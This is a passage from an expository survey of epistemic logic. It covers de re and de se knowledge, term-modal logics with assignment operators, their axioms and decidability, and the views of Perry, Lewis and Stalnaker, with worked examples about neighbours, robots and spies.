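This is false, since different people play the two roles in u2.

Holliday and Perry think that Aloni draws one conclusion too quickly. If Ralph believes that the man at the beach is not a spy, they argue, we should infer that he believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, not that he fails to believe of Ortcutt that he is one. This is a fair point about Ralph, but it doesn't carry over to Ann. She knows nothing about where the woman on the stairs lives, so we can't replace the report of her ignorance with a report of something else she knows. Only the choice of role can explain that report.

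We usually don't notice that we have to choose a role. Schwarz, in *Epistemic counterparts 5*, knows Canberra both as the capital of Australia and as the destination of his most recent international trip. When he says he believes Canberra gets cold in winter, his report has the same truth value whichever role we use, because the same city plays both in every world that fits his beliefs. But in the worlds that fit Ralph's beliefs, different men play Ortcutt's two roles, and a conversation may favour neither role. Schwarz thinks it is then unclear whether "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" is true, false, both or neither, and he notes that his semantics can accommodate any of these answers.

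### A reply on which every way must agree

Corsi and Orlandelli give each world its own people, and links called transitions connect Bo with the people who represent her in Ann's alternatives. The links are relative to the knower, so two people might consider exactly the same worlds possible and still know different things of Bo, because they identify her differently.

Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour if and only if every representative of Bo is a neighbour in every world compatible with what Ann knows. In u2, Bo has two representatives, the person Ann hears and the woman on the stairs, and the woman on the stairs lives somewhere else. So Ann does not know of Bo that she is a neighbour. For the same reason, Ralph believes of Ortcutt neither that he is a spy nor that he is not, whereas Quine holds that Ralph believes both.

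The identity principle, that if x is y the agent knows it, fails here. Corsi and Orlandelli prove that it is valid exactly when nobody has more than one representative in the same world. The corresponding principle for non-identity, that if x is not y the agent knows it, is valid exactly when two people never share a representative. If Bo and her twin share one, Ann can take them for the same woman.

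Requiring every representative to agree causes a problem with strangers. If a man in Lisbon had no representatives in u2, the requirement would hold there automatically. In the actual world he represents himself, which guarantees that what Ann knows is true. She would then know of him everything that was true of him. To avoid this, we can require that everyone have a representative in every compatible world. If a complete stranger is represented by all the people he might be, Ann knows of him only what she knows of everybody.

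This approach also conflicts with an assumption logicians often make, that if Ann does not know something, she knows that she does not know it. In u2 the voice belongs to someone other than the woman on the stairs, and Ann knows of the person she hears that she is a neighbour. So in u1 Ann does not know of Bo that she is a neighbour, but she does not know of Bo that she lacks this knowledge either. To restore the assumption, we would have to let the woman on the stairs represent the person Ann hears even in u2, where they are different people. It seems better to give up the assumption for de re knowledge.

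### The man with a double life

A second test comes from the philosopher Lauri Carlson, whom Corsi and Orlandelli quote. In Julian Symons's novel *The Man Who Killed Himself*, Arthur Brownjohn leads a double life as Major Elsonby Mellon. He deceives the police so well that they accuse him of murdering Mellon. Carlson describes Brownjohn as "someone who might be two different people" as far as the police know. With p for the police, we can write this as:

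∃x∃y (x = y ∧ ¬K_p (x = y))

With rigid variables this is never true. Neo-Russellians must also reject it, strictly speaking, and explain the police's confusion by the guises under which they think of Brownjohn. Kaplan can express it with two suitable names for Brownjohn that the police do not know belong to the same man. Quine can describe the accusation without quantifying into a notional belief, by saying that the police believe, of Brownjohn and Mellon, that the one killed the other. This does not commit them to believing of Brownjohn that he killed himself. For Holliday and Perry, Brownjohn plays two roles, but in some of the police's alternatives different men play them.

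Aloni's covers also make the formula true if x and y have different ones, but they have two drawbacks here. The police might keep one list of everybody connected with the case, with Brownjohn and Mellon as separate entries. That list is a single way of identifying people, but it cannot be a cover because it counts one man twice. Her models also have the same people in every world. If the police think that seven people are involved and there are really six, her models can represent the mistake only if an extra person is available in the actual world. Corsi and Orlandelli can represent it directly, because each world has its own domain and one man may have two representatives.

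The police believe that the man in the dock is a murderer and that Mellon is dead, but they don't realise that the man is Mellon. If believing something under one way of identifying him is enough, they believe of him that he is a murderer, which is the right result, but also that he is dead, which is absurd to say while they are looking at him. If they must believe it under every way of identifying him, they believe neither of these things about him. Anybody in the courtroom would say that they believe he is a murderer and do not believe he is dead. We get this result if the setting selects "the man in the dock" as the relevant way of identifying him.

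### Where the replies part

The table gives the results for Ann, whose neighbour Bo is both the person she hears and the woman on the stairs. The last column concerns Carlson's description of Brownjohn.

| | Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour | Ann does not know of Bo that she is a neighbour | If x is y, does Ann know it? | Might Brownjohn be two people, for all the police know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
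| Rigid variables | false if we match people by sight | true if we match people by sight | yes | no |
| Quine's relational sense | true | false | yes, trivially | yes, by exporting both names |
| Kaplan | true | false | yes, trivially | yes, with two names |
| Neo-Russellians | true | false | yes | no, strictly speaking |
| Aloni | true by hearing | true by sight | only within one cover | yes, with two covers |
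| Holliday and Perry | true for the voice role | true for the stairs role | yes for people, but not for the roles they play | yes, with two roles |
| Corsi and Orlandelli | false | true | only if Bo has one representative in each world | yes |

If Ann knew that her ways of identifying Bo picked out the same person, all the replies would agree that she knows of Bo that she is a neighbour. When she doesn't know this, they disagree about whether she must identify Bo as a neighbour in just one of these ways, in all of them, or in the one that the conversation makes relevant. Corsi and Orlandelli suggest bringing their view closer to Kaplan's by taking their transitions to depend on one relation of acquaintance that is salient in the context. Bo would then have just one representative in u2 when we talk about the noise, and a different one when we talk about the stairs.

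The case of the man in the dock is a good reason to let the conversation select which way of knowing someone is relevant. Bo and the landlord can then both be right about Ann, without the landlord having to mean something weaker than he said. The disadvantage is that when someone hears both stories at once, as Quine's readers do, the conversation may not select either way, and then there is no single answer to whether Ann knows it of Bo.

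Neo-Russellians would still disagree with the others even if everybody accepted this. When Ann hears the muffled voice and sees that it is Bo talking, she rules out u2. On most of the replies, she learns something new about who is who. Neo-Russellians can agree that she has learned that the person she hears is the woman on the stairs, since those are descriptions. But they deny that she has learned of Bo that she is a neighbour, because on their view she already knew that.

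## How can a logic allow agents to be unsure who the other agents are?

So far only Ann's knowledge has mattered, but she may also know some of what her neighbour knows. Suppose a notice on the landing announces that the water will be off tomorrow. Ann may have watched the woman next door read it, or the landlord may have told Ann that "Bo" knows about it. Either way, Ann knows something about another person's knowledge, and she may be unsure who that person is. The logic described so far allows uncertainty about who has a particular name, but the letter on its knowledge operator stands for the same person in every world.

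### Agents as fixed labels

Standard epistemic logic numbers its agents from 1 to n and has one operator for each, K_1 to K_n. In a model, each agent has its own links between worlds. The numbers are part of the notation, not names that people have in the worlds, so K_2 concerns the same agent in every world. Agent 1 may be unsure what agent 2 knows, but not who agent 2 is. The same goes for every agent in every world, so it is common knowledge whom each number refers to, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

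Corsi and Orlandelli point out that different numbers must also refer to different agents. If the landlord tells Ann that Bo knows about the water and that the dentist does, she might wonder whether Bo is the dentist. She can't wonder about this if Bo is agent 2 and the dentist is agent 3, because K_1 K_2 p and K_1 K_3 p would imply that she knows of two different people that they know about the water.

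### Two robots and a call for help

In 1995 the computer scientist A. J. Grove gave an example in which this affects what an agent should do. A robot has broken down and calls for help over a public broadcast system. A second robot is responsible for repairs but may not have heard. If the broken robot can work out that the second robot knows about its trouble, it can wait. Otherwise it should try something else.

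Wang and Seligman name the broken robot a and the repair robot b, and write H(x) for "x needs help". The broken robot has to know that the repair robot knows it needs help. If the robots are unsure of each other's names, "a knows that b knows that a needs help" has four readings, which the obvious formula, K_a K_b H(a), does not separate. Wang and Seligman separate them with an assignment operator, [x := a], which makes x stand for whichever robot actually has the name a.

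| | Formula | What the broken robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | K_a K_b H(a) | Whichever robot has the name b knows that whichever robot has the name a needs help. |
| (ii) | [x := a] K_a K_b H(x) | Whichever robot has the name b knows of the broken robot that it needs help. |
| (iii) | [y := b] K_a K_y H(a) | The repair robot knows that whichever robot has the name a needs help. |
| (iv) | [x := a][y := b] K_a K_y H(x) | The repair robot knows of the broken robot that it needs help. |

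Under (i) and (iii), the listener may have heard a name without knowing which robot has it, and so may not know which robot to help. Under (i) and (ii), the broken robot may not know which robot has the name b. For all it knows, b is a floor cleaner that was listening, and the repair robot heard nothing. Only (iv) rules out both problems, so only (iv) could let the broken robot stop calling.

Even (iv) is not quite enough, because "the repair robot" is our description of b and does not occur in the formula. Suppose the broken robot sees another robot turn towards it and knows of that robot that it has noticed the breakdown. The other robot is in fact b, but the broken robot has no idea that b does repairs. Then (iv) is true, and the broken robot should still keep calling. If M(y) means "y does the repairs", what it needs to know is

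[x := a][y := b] K_a (M(y) ∧ K_y H(x))

The broken robot must also realise that x is itself, which is a matter of de se knowledge.

The obvious formula causes no problem when the robots know who has which name. If the broken robot knows who b is, and knows that b knows of the broken robot that its name is a, then (i) implies (iv).

### Putting names and variables on the knowledge operator

The robots' formulas combine two devices, one of which is K_t, where t may be a name or a variable. Logics with this operator are called term-modal, after the title of a 2001 paper by Fitting, Thalmann and Voronkov. G. H. von Wright had already suggested in 1951 that epistemic logic could be extended to expressions like "known to somebody" and "unknown to everybody", but he left the extension to others. In term-modal logic, ∃x K_x p means that somebody knows that p, and ∀x (P(x) → K_x p) might mean that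 every police officer knows it.

The other device is the assignment operator. In *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic*, Kooi (2008) brought it into epistemic logic from dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs. In a program, x := t stores the value of t in x.

In a model, the links between worlds now belong to the people themselves and not to their names. The two rules are:

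- K_t φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world that the person t refers to at w cannot tell apart from w.
- [x := t] φ is true at w if φ is true at w once x stands for the person t refers to at w.

To evaluate K_Bo p at a world, we find who is named Bo there and then look at that person's alternatives. The knower may therefore differ from world to world. By contrast, once x has a value, K_x concerns the same person in every world.

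The assignment operator [x := Bo] works like a quantifier whose only possible value is Bo. [x := Bo] K_a N(a,x) is equivalent to ∃x (x = Bo ∧ K_a N(a,x)), the formula for "Ann knows of Bo that she is a neighbour". Likewise, [x := Bo] K_a (x = Bo) is equivalent to Hintikka's formula for Ann knowing who Bo is. Wang and Seligman can therefore leave quantifiers out of their language and still express a good deal of de re knowledge. The language can't express that Ann knows of somebody or other that they are her neighbour, unless it has a name for that person.

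They also prove that the assignment operator adds expressive power to this small language. Suppose "the key-holder" is Bo in one world and Cy in a second, and every variable stands for Cy. Two models differ only in whether Bo is tall in the second world. Without the assignment operator, no formula can tell the models apart, because every name and variable refers to Cy in the second world. Applying [x := the key-holder] in the first world makes x stand for Bo, and x still stands for her in the second, so a formula can then distinguish the models by whether x is tall there.

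Wang and Seligman's example of the killing shows how the parts combine. Charles saw Bob kill Adam but knows neither man's name. With M(x,y) for "x killed y", his situation is

[x := Bob][y := Adam] (K_Charles M(x,y) ∧ ¬K_Charles (x = Bob ∧ y = Adam))

(Their printed version has the two names the wrong way round in the last part. That makes the part trivially true, since nobody can know that Bob is Adam.)

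### Knowing what the neighbour knows

Let p mean that the water will be off tomorrow. In case B, Ann watches the woman next door read the notice, and Ann has read it too. In case C, the landlord tells Ann that the water will be off and that Bo knows it. Ann's knowledge in the two cases is:

- Case B: [x := Bo] K_a K_x p
- Case C: K_a K_Bo p

Neither formula implies the other. To see that the case B formula can be true while the case C formula is false, take the worlds w1 and w3 from the earlier model. The person next door is d1 in both, but the name Bo belongs to d1 in w1 and to d2 in w3. For each world, add a copy in which the water stays on. Ann and d1 can rule out the copies because they have read the notice, but d2 hasn't read it and can't rule them out. In both of Ann's alternatives, d1 knows that the water will be off, so the case B formula is true. The case C formula is false because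 in w3 the person named Bo is d2, who doesn't know that the water will be off.

In case C, Ann's alternatives are w1, where d1 is named Bo, and w4, where d2 is. In each world, the person named Bo knows about the water and the other person does not, so K_a K_Bo p is true. The case B formula is false because d1 knows about the water in w1 but not in w4. If Ann meets the woman on the stairs in case C, she cannot tell whether to warn her.

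With quantifiers we can also describe case A. Ann hears the plumber call through the letterbox next door that the water will be off, and hears somebody answer. She then knows that she has a neighbour who knows about the water:

K_a ∃x (N(a,x) ∧ K_x p)

But there is nobody of whom she knows this, so ∃x K_a (N(a,x) ∧ K_x p) is false.

Kooi treats quantifiers as assignments too. His "wildcard" assignment, x := ?, lets x stand for anybody, so "someone" and "Bo" differ only in how x gets its value. In both cases, the knowledge is de re if x gets its value outside the scope of the knowledge operator, and de dicto if x gets it inside.

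Wildcards also make it possible to state common knowledge without listing the agents. In Kooi's formula, p is common knowledge if it is true in every world reachable in any number of steps, where each step picks an agent and moves to a world that this agent cannot rule out. If each step may pick only tenants, the formula expresses common knowledge among the tenants, even when they are unsure who the tenants are.

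Corsi and Orlandelli's knowledge operator includes a list of the people the knowledge is about. In their notation, |t : c/x| P(x) means that t knows of c that c is P, while |t : ⋆| P(c) means that t knows that c is P, where the star marks an empty list. They count four readings for the robots as well, and say that the right one depends on the situation. Each operator has its own list because each knower may have a different set of representatives for Bo in other worlds, whereas in Wang and Seligman's logic one assignment is enough for any number of knowledge operators that follow.

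Wang and Seligman's notation resembles Quine's relational sense. The choice of notation makes little difference in the simple cases about Ann. It matters when someone knows Bo in two ways without realising that both are Bo, because their variables cannot represent that.

### Not knowing that the agent of your own name knows something

Epistemic logicians often assume positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Negative introspection, which we met earlier, is the principle that whoever does not know something knows that they do not. In term-modal logic, both principles are valid when a variable stands for the knower, because they follow from the way each person's links connect worlds, but neither is valid when a name stands for the knower.

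Kooi gives a countermodel with three worlds and two agents. In the building, his model might describe the loudest tenant, who is in fact Bo. She has read the notice, but she has no idea that she is the loudest and thinks it might be Cy. (Here "Bo" and "Cy" are our labels for two people, not names that they might lack.)

| World | Loudest tenant | Will the water be off? |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | Bo | yes |
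| v | Cy | yes |
| u | Cy | no |

Bo cannot tell w from v but can rule out u. Cy cannot tell any of the three worlds apart. In w, the loudest tenant is Bo, and she knows that the water will be off because it will be off in both w and v. In v, the loudest tenant is Cy, who does not know this because she cannot rule out u, where the water will stay on. Since Bo cannot rule out v, in w the loudest tenant does not know that the loudest tenant knows about the water. Kooi's own example is the worst student, who may know that Scott wrote *Waverley* without knowing that the worst student knows it.

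Negative introspection fails in an even smaller model. Suppose the water will stay on, Cy knows whether it will, and Bo, the loudest tenant, does not. For all Bo knows, the water will be off and the loudest tenant is Cy, who knows it will be off. So the loudest tenant does not know that the water will be off, but she also does not know that the loudest tenant lacks this knowledge.

The failure concerns only the description. If c stands for "the loudest tenant", K_c p does imply

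[x := c] K_c K_x p

This means that the loudest tenant knows, of that very person, that they know about the water. Whether Bo could express this by saying "I know" is a further question, which egocentric logics address more directly. Introspection also holds again for a name if the person who has the name knows that they have it. People usually know their own names, but they often don't know that a description like "the loudest tenant" applies to them.

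The principle that whatever someone knows is true has no exceptions of this kind, whoever the loudest tenant turns out to be.

### Finding the axioms

Wang and Seligman's axioms for knowledge reflect these results. They state both introspection and the principle that knowledge implies truth only for variables, but the second principle can be derived for names. Suppose Bo knows that p, and let z stand for Bo. Then z knows that p, so p is true by the axiom for variables, and since z doesn't occur in p, we can drop the assignment. The same argument does not give introspection for names. It shows that z knows that z knows that p, but getting from there to "Bo knows that Bo knows that p" would require replacing z with the name inside the scope of a knowledge operator.

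Names for the same person can replace each other in simple statements, and also as the subscript of an operator that is not inside another operator. If Bo is the dentist, then Bo knows about the water if and only if the dentist does.

The usual way to prove that axioms are complete, meaning that every valid formula can be derived from them, is to build a model out of consistent sets of formulas, one for each world. In this logic, every world must contain the same people. The Barcan formula helps to ensure this in logics with quantifiers, but a language without quantifiers cannot express it. Wang and Seligman therefore build the worlds one after another. When a name needs a bearer in a new world, they first try the people they already have. If none of them will do, they add a new person and stipulate that this person is distinct from all the others. At the end they can put everyone into a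 single domain without contradiction.

The axioms remain unsettled for languages that also have quantifiers. Sawasaki found that the 2020 system of Liberman and colleagues cannot prove that if x is Bo and x is tall, then Bo is tall. Sawasaki also shows that the same gap appears in an ordinary modal logic with a single operator if it has identity and non-rigid names, so the term-modal part is not the cause.

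Liberman and colleagues published an erratum in 2023, two years before Sawasaki's proof, but it corrected two other points, the way the logic represents actions and an axiom for reasoning about their effects.

Sawasaki suggests that a small change to a system in the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, by Fagin and colleagues, might be enough. That system lets names replace each other wherever no knowledge operator occurs. But the book omits the completeness proof, and Sawasaki knew of no detailed proof for any such system. It would be surprising if none existed, since the missing principle is elementary, but the question is open for now.

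### Which of these logics are decidable?

A logic is decidable if a mechanical procedure can determine, for any formula, whether it is valid. Ordinary epistemic logic with K_1 to K_n is decidable, but decidability is easily lost once we can quantify over knowers. Wang and Seligman cite a proof that term-modal logic is undecidable even without predicates, when we can state only what people know.

Kooi's logic is harder still, because it can also express common knowledge. No finite set of axioms and rules can generate all its valid formulas.

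Researchers have therefore looked for restricted languages that are decidable. One restriction allows at most one free variable in the scope of each knowledge operator, and another allows only two variables in the whole formula. Padmanabha and Ramanujam (2019), in *Two variable fragment of Term Modal Logic*, proved that term-modal logic with two variables is decidable, whereas ordinary first-order modal logic is undecidable even with two variables. Liberman and colleagues proved decidability for a finite number of agents. This fits the example of Ann's two candidates, where a list of people could replace a quantifier.

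In *A Decidable Bundled Fragment of First-Order Modal Logic Without Finite Model Property* (2025), Joshi and Padmanabha proved the related result that a fragment of first-order modal logic is decidable. The fragment allows "someone" only directly before or directly after the modal operator. If K is the operator and N(x) means "x is a neighbour", the fragment includes both the de re formula ∃x K N(x) and the de dicto formula K ∃x N(x), so these patterns alone do not make such logics undecidable.

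The proof could not use the usual method of checking all models up to a certain size, because some formulas in the fragment are true only in models with infinitely many individuals. The result covers a language with a single operator and no names or identity, and models whose domain may grow from one world to the next. It does not carry over directly to knowledge, because growing domains do not suit knowledge.

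Wang and Seligman conjectured in 2018 that their own logic is decidable, but they did not prove it. Without names the logic is decidable, because its formulas translate into a decidable part of first-order logic. Names translate into functions that assign a person to each world, and adding functions to that part of first-order logic can make it undecidable. They remarked that their logic was close to the boundary of decidability and might be undecidable. *Quantifier-free epistemic term-modal logic with assignment operator* (Wang, Wei and Seligman, 2022) develops the logic further, giving complete axioms for models with fixed and varying domains and results on decidability.

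One can also give up K_t and keep the assignment operator, as *De Re Updates* (2021) does to study announcements. Ann can then still know something of Bo, or of whoever has the name Bo, but the knowers have fixed labels again.

### Agents who may not be there

If Ann is unsure who her neighbours are, she may also be unsure whether some of them exist. Yu Wei handled this in slides for a 2019 talk, *Call Me by Your Name*, by giving each world its own domain. A person has alternatives only in worlds where they exist. Anyone who exists cannot rule out the world they are in, so "t exists" is equivalent to "there is something that t cannot rule out" and needs no symbol of its own. Wei compares this to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am."

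The drawback is that if Bo does not exist in some world, she has no alternatives there, so every formula is vacuously true in all of them. Bo then "knows" everything in that world, including contradictions. Wei therefore applies the axiom that knowledge implies truth only to people who exist.

*Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* (late 2025) avoids the problem by changing the language. The paper concerns models from distributed computing in which agents may "die". In some earlier logics for these models, dead agents know everything, while in others, statements about dead agents have no truth value. In both kinds of logic, "a knows that b knows that c has property p" can be true even when a cannot rule out that b is dead.

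The assignment operators, which are the only place for names in this language, are of two kinds. [x := Bo] φ means that if Bo exists, φ is true of her, and ⟨x := Bo⟩ φ means that Bo exists and φ is true of her. In Wang and Seligman's logic the corresponding pair are equivalent, because a name always has a bearer. Here "Ann knows that Bo knows that Cy has a key" must give way to one of four more exact statements. Ann knows that

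- if Bo exists, she knows that if Cy exists, he has a key;
- if Bo exists, she knows that Cy exists and has a key;
- Bo exists and knows that if Cy exists, he has a key;
- Bo exists and knows that Cy exists and has a key.

If we also state that Ann exists, the formula for the statement that begins with "if" and ends with "Cy exists and has a key" is

⟨x := Ann⟩ K_x [y := Bo] K_y ⟨z := Cy⟩ P(z)

Suppose Bo doesn't exist in one of Ann's alternatives, and knows about Cy and his key in the others. Then both statements that begin "if Bo exists" are true, and both that begin "Bo exists" are false. We can evaluate all four without deciding what Bo knows in the alternative where he doesn't exist.

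The paper gives complete axioms for this logic and proves that it is decidable. But the set of agents is fixed and finite, and each name belongs to the same agent wherever that agent exists, so Ann can be unsure whether Bo is still in the building, but not which of the people in it is Bo. The language also doesn't allow a variable inside the scope of "knows" to get its value from outside, so [x := Bo] K_a N(a,x) is not a formula.

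## What is different about knowing that you yourself are a neighbour?

If Bo is Ann's neighbour, Ann is Bo's neighbour too. But Ann can know this even if Bo has no idea that she lives next door to anyone called Ann.

Suppose a friend of Ann's is in a café, complaining to Bo about the radio that keeps Ann awake at night. He points across the room and says, "That's Ann's neighbour, the woman by the window." Bo sees the woman and agrees that she is inconsiderate. Neither of them has noticed that the far wall is a mirror and that he is pointing at Bo's reflection.

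Bo now knows of a particular woman that she is Ann's neighbour. This is de re knowledge about Bo, because she is that woman. But Bo would not say "I am Ann's neighbour", and she will play the radio tonight as usual. She lacks de se knowledge (Latin for "about oneself"), which is knowledge about oneself as oneself, the kind people express with "I".

Names may not help either. If Bo lost her memory and read a list of tenants, she could learn that Bo is Ann's neighbour without knowing that she herself is.

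### The shopper and the amnesiac

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter. He stopped following it when he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his new belief was "I am making a mess."

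Perry argues that no other expression can replace "I" here. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which itself contains "I". Using a description instead of his name has the same problem, and the description may not be true of him. He might think of himself as the only bearded philosopher in the shop, having forgotten that he had shaved.

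De re belief does not explain why Perry stops either. He imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter, in which he sees a man pushing a cart and doesn't recognise himself. He points and says, "He is making a mess." He then believes this of John Perry, but instead of stopping he speeds up to catch the man.

Ralph thinks of one man, Ortcutt, in two ways, and his trouble ends when he finds out who is who. An example in Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977) suggests that knowing something about yourself is different. A bear is about to attack Perry, and you and he both know it. He rolls up in a ball and you run for help. Nobody is confused about who anyone is, and you both believe the same thing of the same man, yet you act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* treats this as a separate argument for de se belief, because it doesn't depend on anyone's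 ignorance.

Perry concludes that we must distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state and will all look in their carts, although each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

His best-known example is Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. If the biography gives his address, he can learn that Lingens lives next door to Ann. But however much he reads, he won't know who or where he is until he can say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and name the aisle and floor he is on.

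### Lewis's two gods

Each book that Lingens reads rules out some possible worlds. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis extended the example to two gods who have ruled out every world but the one they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, they know every true proposition, yet neither knows which god he is.

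Lewis proposed that the object of a belief is a property, which believers ascribe to themselves. Perry stopped when he ascribed to himself the property of making a mess. Believing that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is likewise ascribing to yourself the property of living in a world where it does. Every proposition corresponds to such a property, but being Ann's neighbour corresponds to no proposition, because some inhabitants of a world are her neighbours and others aren't. For Lewis, de dicto belief is therefore a special case of de se belief.

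The same scheme applies to Bo in the café. At first she ascribes to herself the property of looking at a woman who is Ann's neighbour. Her belief is about Bo because Bo is the woman she is looking at. When she notices the mirror, she ascribes the property of being Ann's neighbour directly to herself.

Lewis also gives an argument based on choice. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two amnesiacs, each lost in a library. One is on the sixth floor at Stanford and must go down to get out, while the other is on a low floor of the Widener stacks at Harvard and must go up. In a world where both men go down, Lingens escapes if he is the Stanford man and stays lost if he is the Widener man. He needs to distinguish these outcomes to decide what to do, but they belong to the same world, so no set of worlds contains one without the other.

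Someone might reply that the gods are unsure between two worlds, W and V, which are exactly alike except that the gods have swapped places. Lewis answers that even if a god knows that he lives in W, he still doesn't know which of its two mountains he is on.

### Stalnaker's reply

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker denies that the gods are possible. On his view, a god who really knew that he lived in W and not in V would know who he was. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* reconstructs this view as the rule that in any world you might be living in, there is only one person you might be. Under this rule, being unsure who you are always involves being unsure which world you are in, and ordinary propositions are enough as objects of belief.

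*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* applies the rule to Lingens using two worlds. In the actual world, Lingens is the amnesiac in the library, and he is hungry. In the other, the hungry amnesiac in the library is Perry, and Lingens is somewhere else and not hungry. For all Lingens knows, he is Perry in the second world. So he can truly say "I know that I am hungry" and "I don't know that Lingens is hungry." The proposition he doesn't know is an ordinary one, true in the first world and false in the second.

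Bo's case works in the same way. In one of her alternatives, the woman looking across the café is the woman by the window, and in the other they are different people. So Bo doesn't know an ordinary fact about the café. But the models still have to mark which person Bo might be in each world, and a world marked in this way is called a centred world. Stalnaker uses centred worlds to describe the believer's state, but he takes what she believes to be an ordinary proposition.

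Part of his reason concerns communication. Suppose Bo tells Ann, "I am your neighbour", and Ann believes her. Ann does not ascribe to herself the property of being Ann's neighbour, so on Lewis's account she doesn't come to believe what Bo believes. Stalnaker (2020) points out in *The essential contextual* that even the amnesiacs in these stories can talk with other people. Lewis's defenders have replied either that Bo asserts an ordinary proposition related to her belief, or that she asserts what she believes and Ann grasps a suitably related content. The second reply gives up the idea that understanding someone means sharing a content.

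*Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* also finds that negative introspection fails for Lingens, who doesn't know that he is Lingens. He is hungry, so he doesn't know that Lingens isn't hungry. But he can't rule out that Lingens is someone else who is well fed and aware of it, so he doesn't know that Lingens lacks this knowledge. The paper counts this against Stalnaker, who accepts introspection for belief and several other attitudes. The failure looks no worse than the case of the loudest tenant, who doesn't know that she is the loudest. The paper itself proves that such failures disappear in a language whose only term for a person is "I".

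The remaining disagreement between Lewis and Stalnaker is whether one world can contain two people either of whom, for all you know, might be you. Lewis thought this was surely possible. The example of the gods makes it easy to imagine, but only because it gives them an equally good view of everything. Bo sees the café from one particular chair, so she will always be missing some ordinary fact, and either account can explain her case.

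### Formulas that are true of a person

Logicians have built languages in which "I" needs no separate symbol. Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Epistemic Logic with Agentically Non-rigid Designators*, trace the idea to Arthur Prior, whose egocentric logic evaluated formulas at people instead of worlds. In that logic, "sick" is a complete formula, true of some people and false of others. Grove and Halpern combined evaluation at people with evaluation at worlds, so that a formula is true or false of a person in a world.

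The friendship logic of Seligman, Liu and Girard (2013), in *Facebook and the epistemic logic of friendship*, works in this way. Its main rules, for a person d in a world w, are:

- p is true of d at w if d has the property p there.
- The name n is true of d at w if d is the person with that name. It means "I am n".
- Kφ is true of d at w if φ is true of d at every world that d cannot tell apart from w. K means "I know that".
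- Fφ is true of d at w if φ is true at w of everyone who is d's friend there. F means "all my friends".
- @_n φ is true of d at w if φ is true of n there, whoever d is.

⟨F⟩φ means "I have a friend who is φ". Friendship can be any symmetric relation that nobody has to themselves, so we can read F as "all my neighbours". ⟨F⟩a then means "Ann is my neighbour", and K⟨F⟩a is true of Bo if she knows that Ann is her neighbour.

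Because formulas express properties, what someone knows must be true of that person but need not be true of anyone else. Nishimura (2024), in *Agent-Knowledge Logic for Alternative Epistemic Logic*, gives an example: Andy's knowing that he has a pollen allergy doesn't imply that I have one.

### Does "knows of itself" mean "I know that I am"?

Term-modal logic, in which a variable can stand for the knower, has a formula that looks as if it expresses de se knowledge:

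∃x K_x N(x,a)

The formula means that some agent knows of itself that it is a neighbour of Ann. (Strictly, N(x,a) means that Ann is a neighbour of x, which is equivalent.) But the formula doesn't require the agent to realise that the neighbour is itself.

This is clearest in the case of the two gods, where there is only one world, so whatever is true there counts as known. The formula for "someone knows of himself that he lives on the tallest mountain" is therefore true, although neither god could say "I live on the tallest mountain."

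For Bo, the result depends on how we match people across worlds. Suppose d1 is Bo and d2 is another customer.

| World | Woman looking across the café | Woman by the window, who is Ann's neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| m1 (actual) | d1 | d1 |
| m2 | d1 | d2 |
| m3 | d2 | d1 |

If d1's alternatives are m1 and m2, we are tracking d1 as the person who is looking. K_x N(x,a) is then false when x stands for d1, which fits the fact that Bo would not say "I am Ann's neighbour." If d1's alternatives are m1 and m3, we are tracking d1 as the woman by the window, and the formula is true. Bo's situation is the same in both models, since in each she can't tell whether the woman looking is the woman by the window.

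So the formula expresses de re knowledge about the person one happens to be. It expresses de se knowledge only if we stipulate that, in all of a person's alternatives, that person is the one the knower would call "I".

Friendship logic makes the same stipulation. K⟨F⟩a is true of Bo under exactly the conditions that make K_x N(x,a) true when x stands for Bo, because the rule for K moves to other worlds but keeps the person fixed. If we accept this, we can reasonably read K as "I know". But names in this logic belong to the same person in every world, so everyone named n knows "I am n", and no model can include Lingens, who does not know that he is Lingens.

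To represent the god on the tallest mountain, we can let K change the person as well as the world. Kφ is then true of d at w if φ is true of e at v for every person e and world v such that, for all d knows, d is e and v is the actual world. One of the god's alternatives has him on the tallest mountain, and another, in the same world, has him on the coldest. "I know that I live on the tallest mountain" is therefore false of him, which is the right result. Stalnaker's rule would exclude this model but allow the one for Lingens.

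### What I know about my friends and what they know about themselves

Putting K and F in different orders gives two quite different statements:

- KFp: I know that all my friends are p.
- FKp: each of my friends knows that they are p.

KFp means that I know all my friends are p. It is true if, in each of my epistemic alternatives, everyone who is my friend there is p. Ann can therefore know from her lease that all her neighbours pay for the lift without knowing who any of them are. FKp means that each of my actual friends has de se knowledge they could express by saying "I am p". I need not know anything about this knowledge, because we evaluate it using each friend's own alternatives.

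The example in Seligman, Liu and Girard's *Knowledge, Friendship and Social Announcements* is set in Berlin in 1978, where the Stasi, the East German secret police, have uncovered a spy network. Bella is friends with Charlie and Erik, who are not friends with each other. Of the three, only Erik is a spy. All spies know who the other spies are, and Bella knows that Charlie is not one. Spies and their friends are in danger because the police will interrogate them all.

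The model has four worlds:

| World | Spies | People in danger |
|---|---|---|
| u0 (actual) | Erik | Bella, Erik |
| u1 | nobody | nobody |
| u2 | Bella | Bella, Charlie, Erik |
| u3 | Bella, Erik | Bella, Charlie, Erik |

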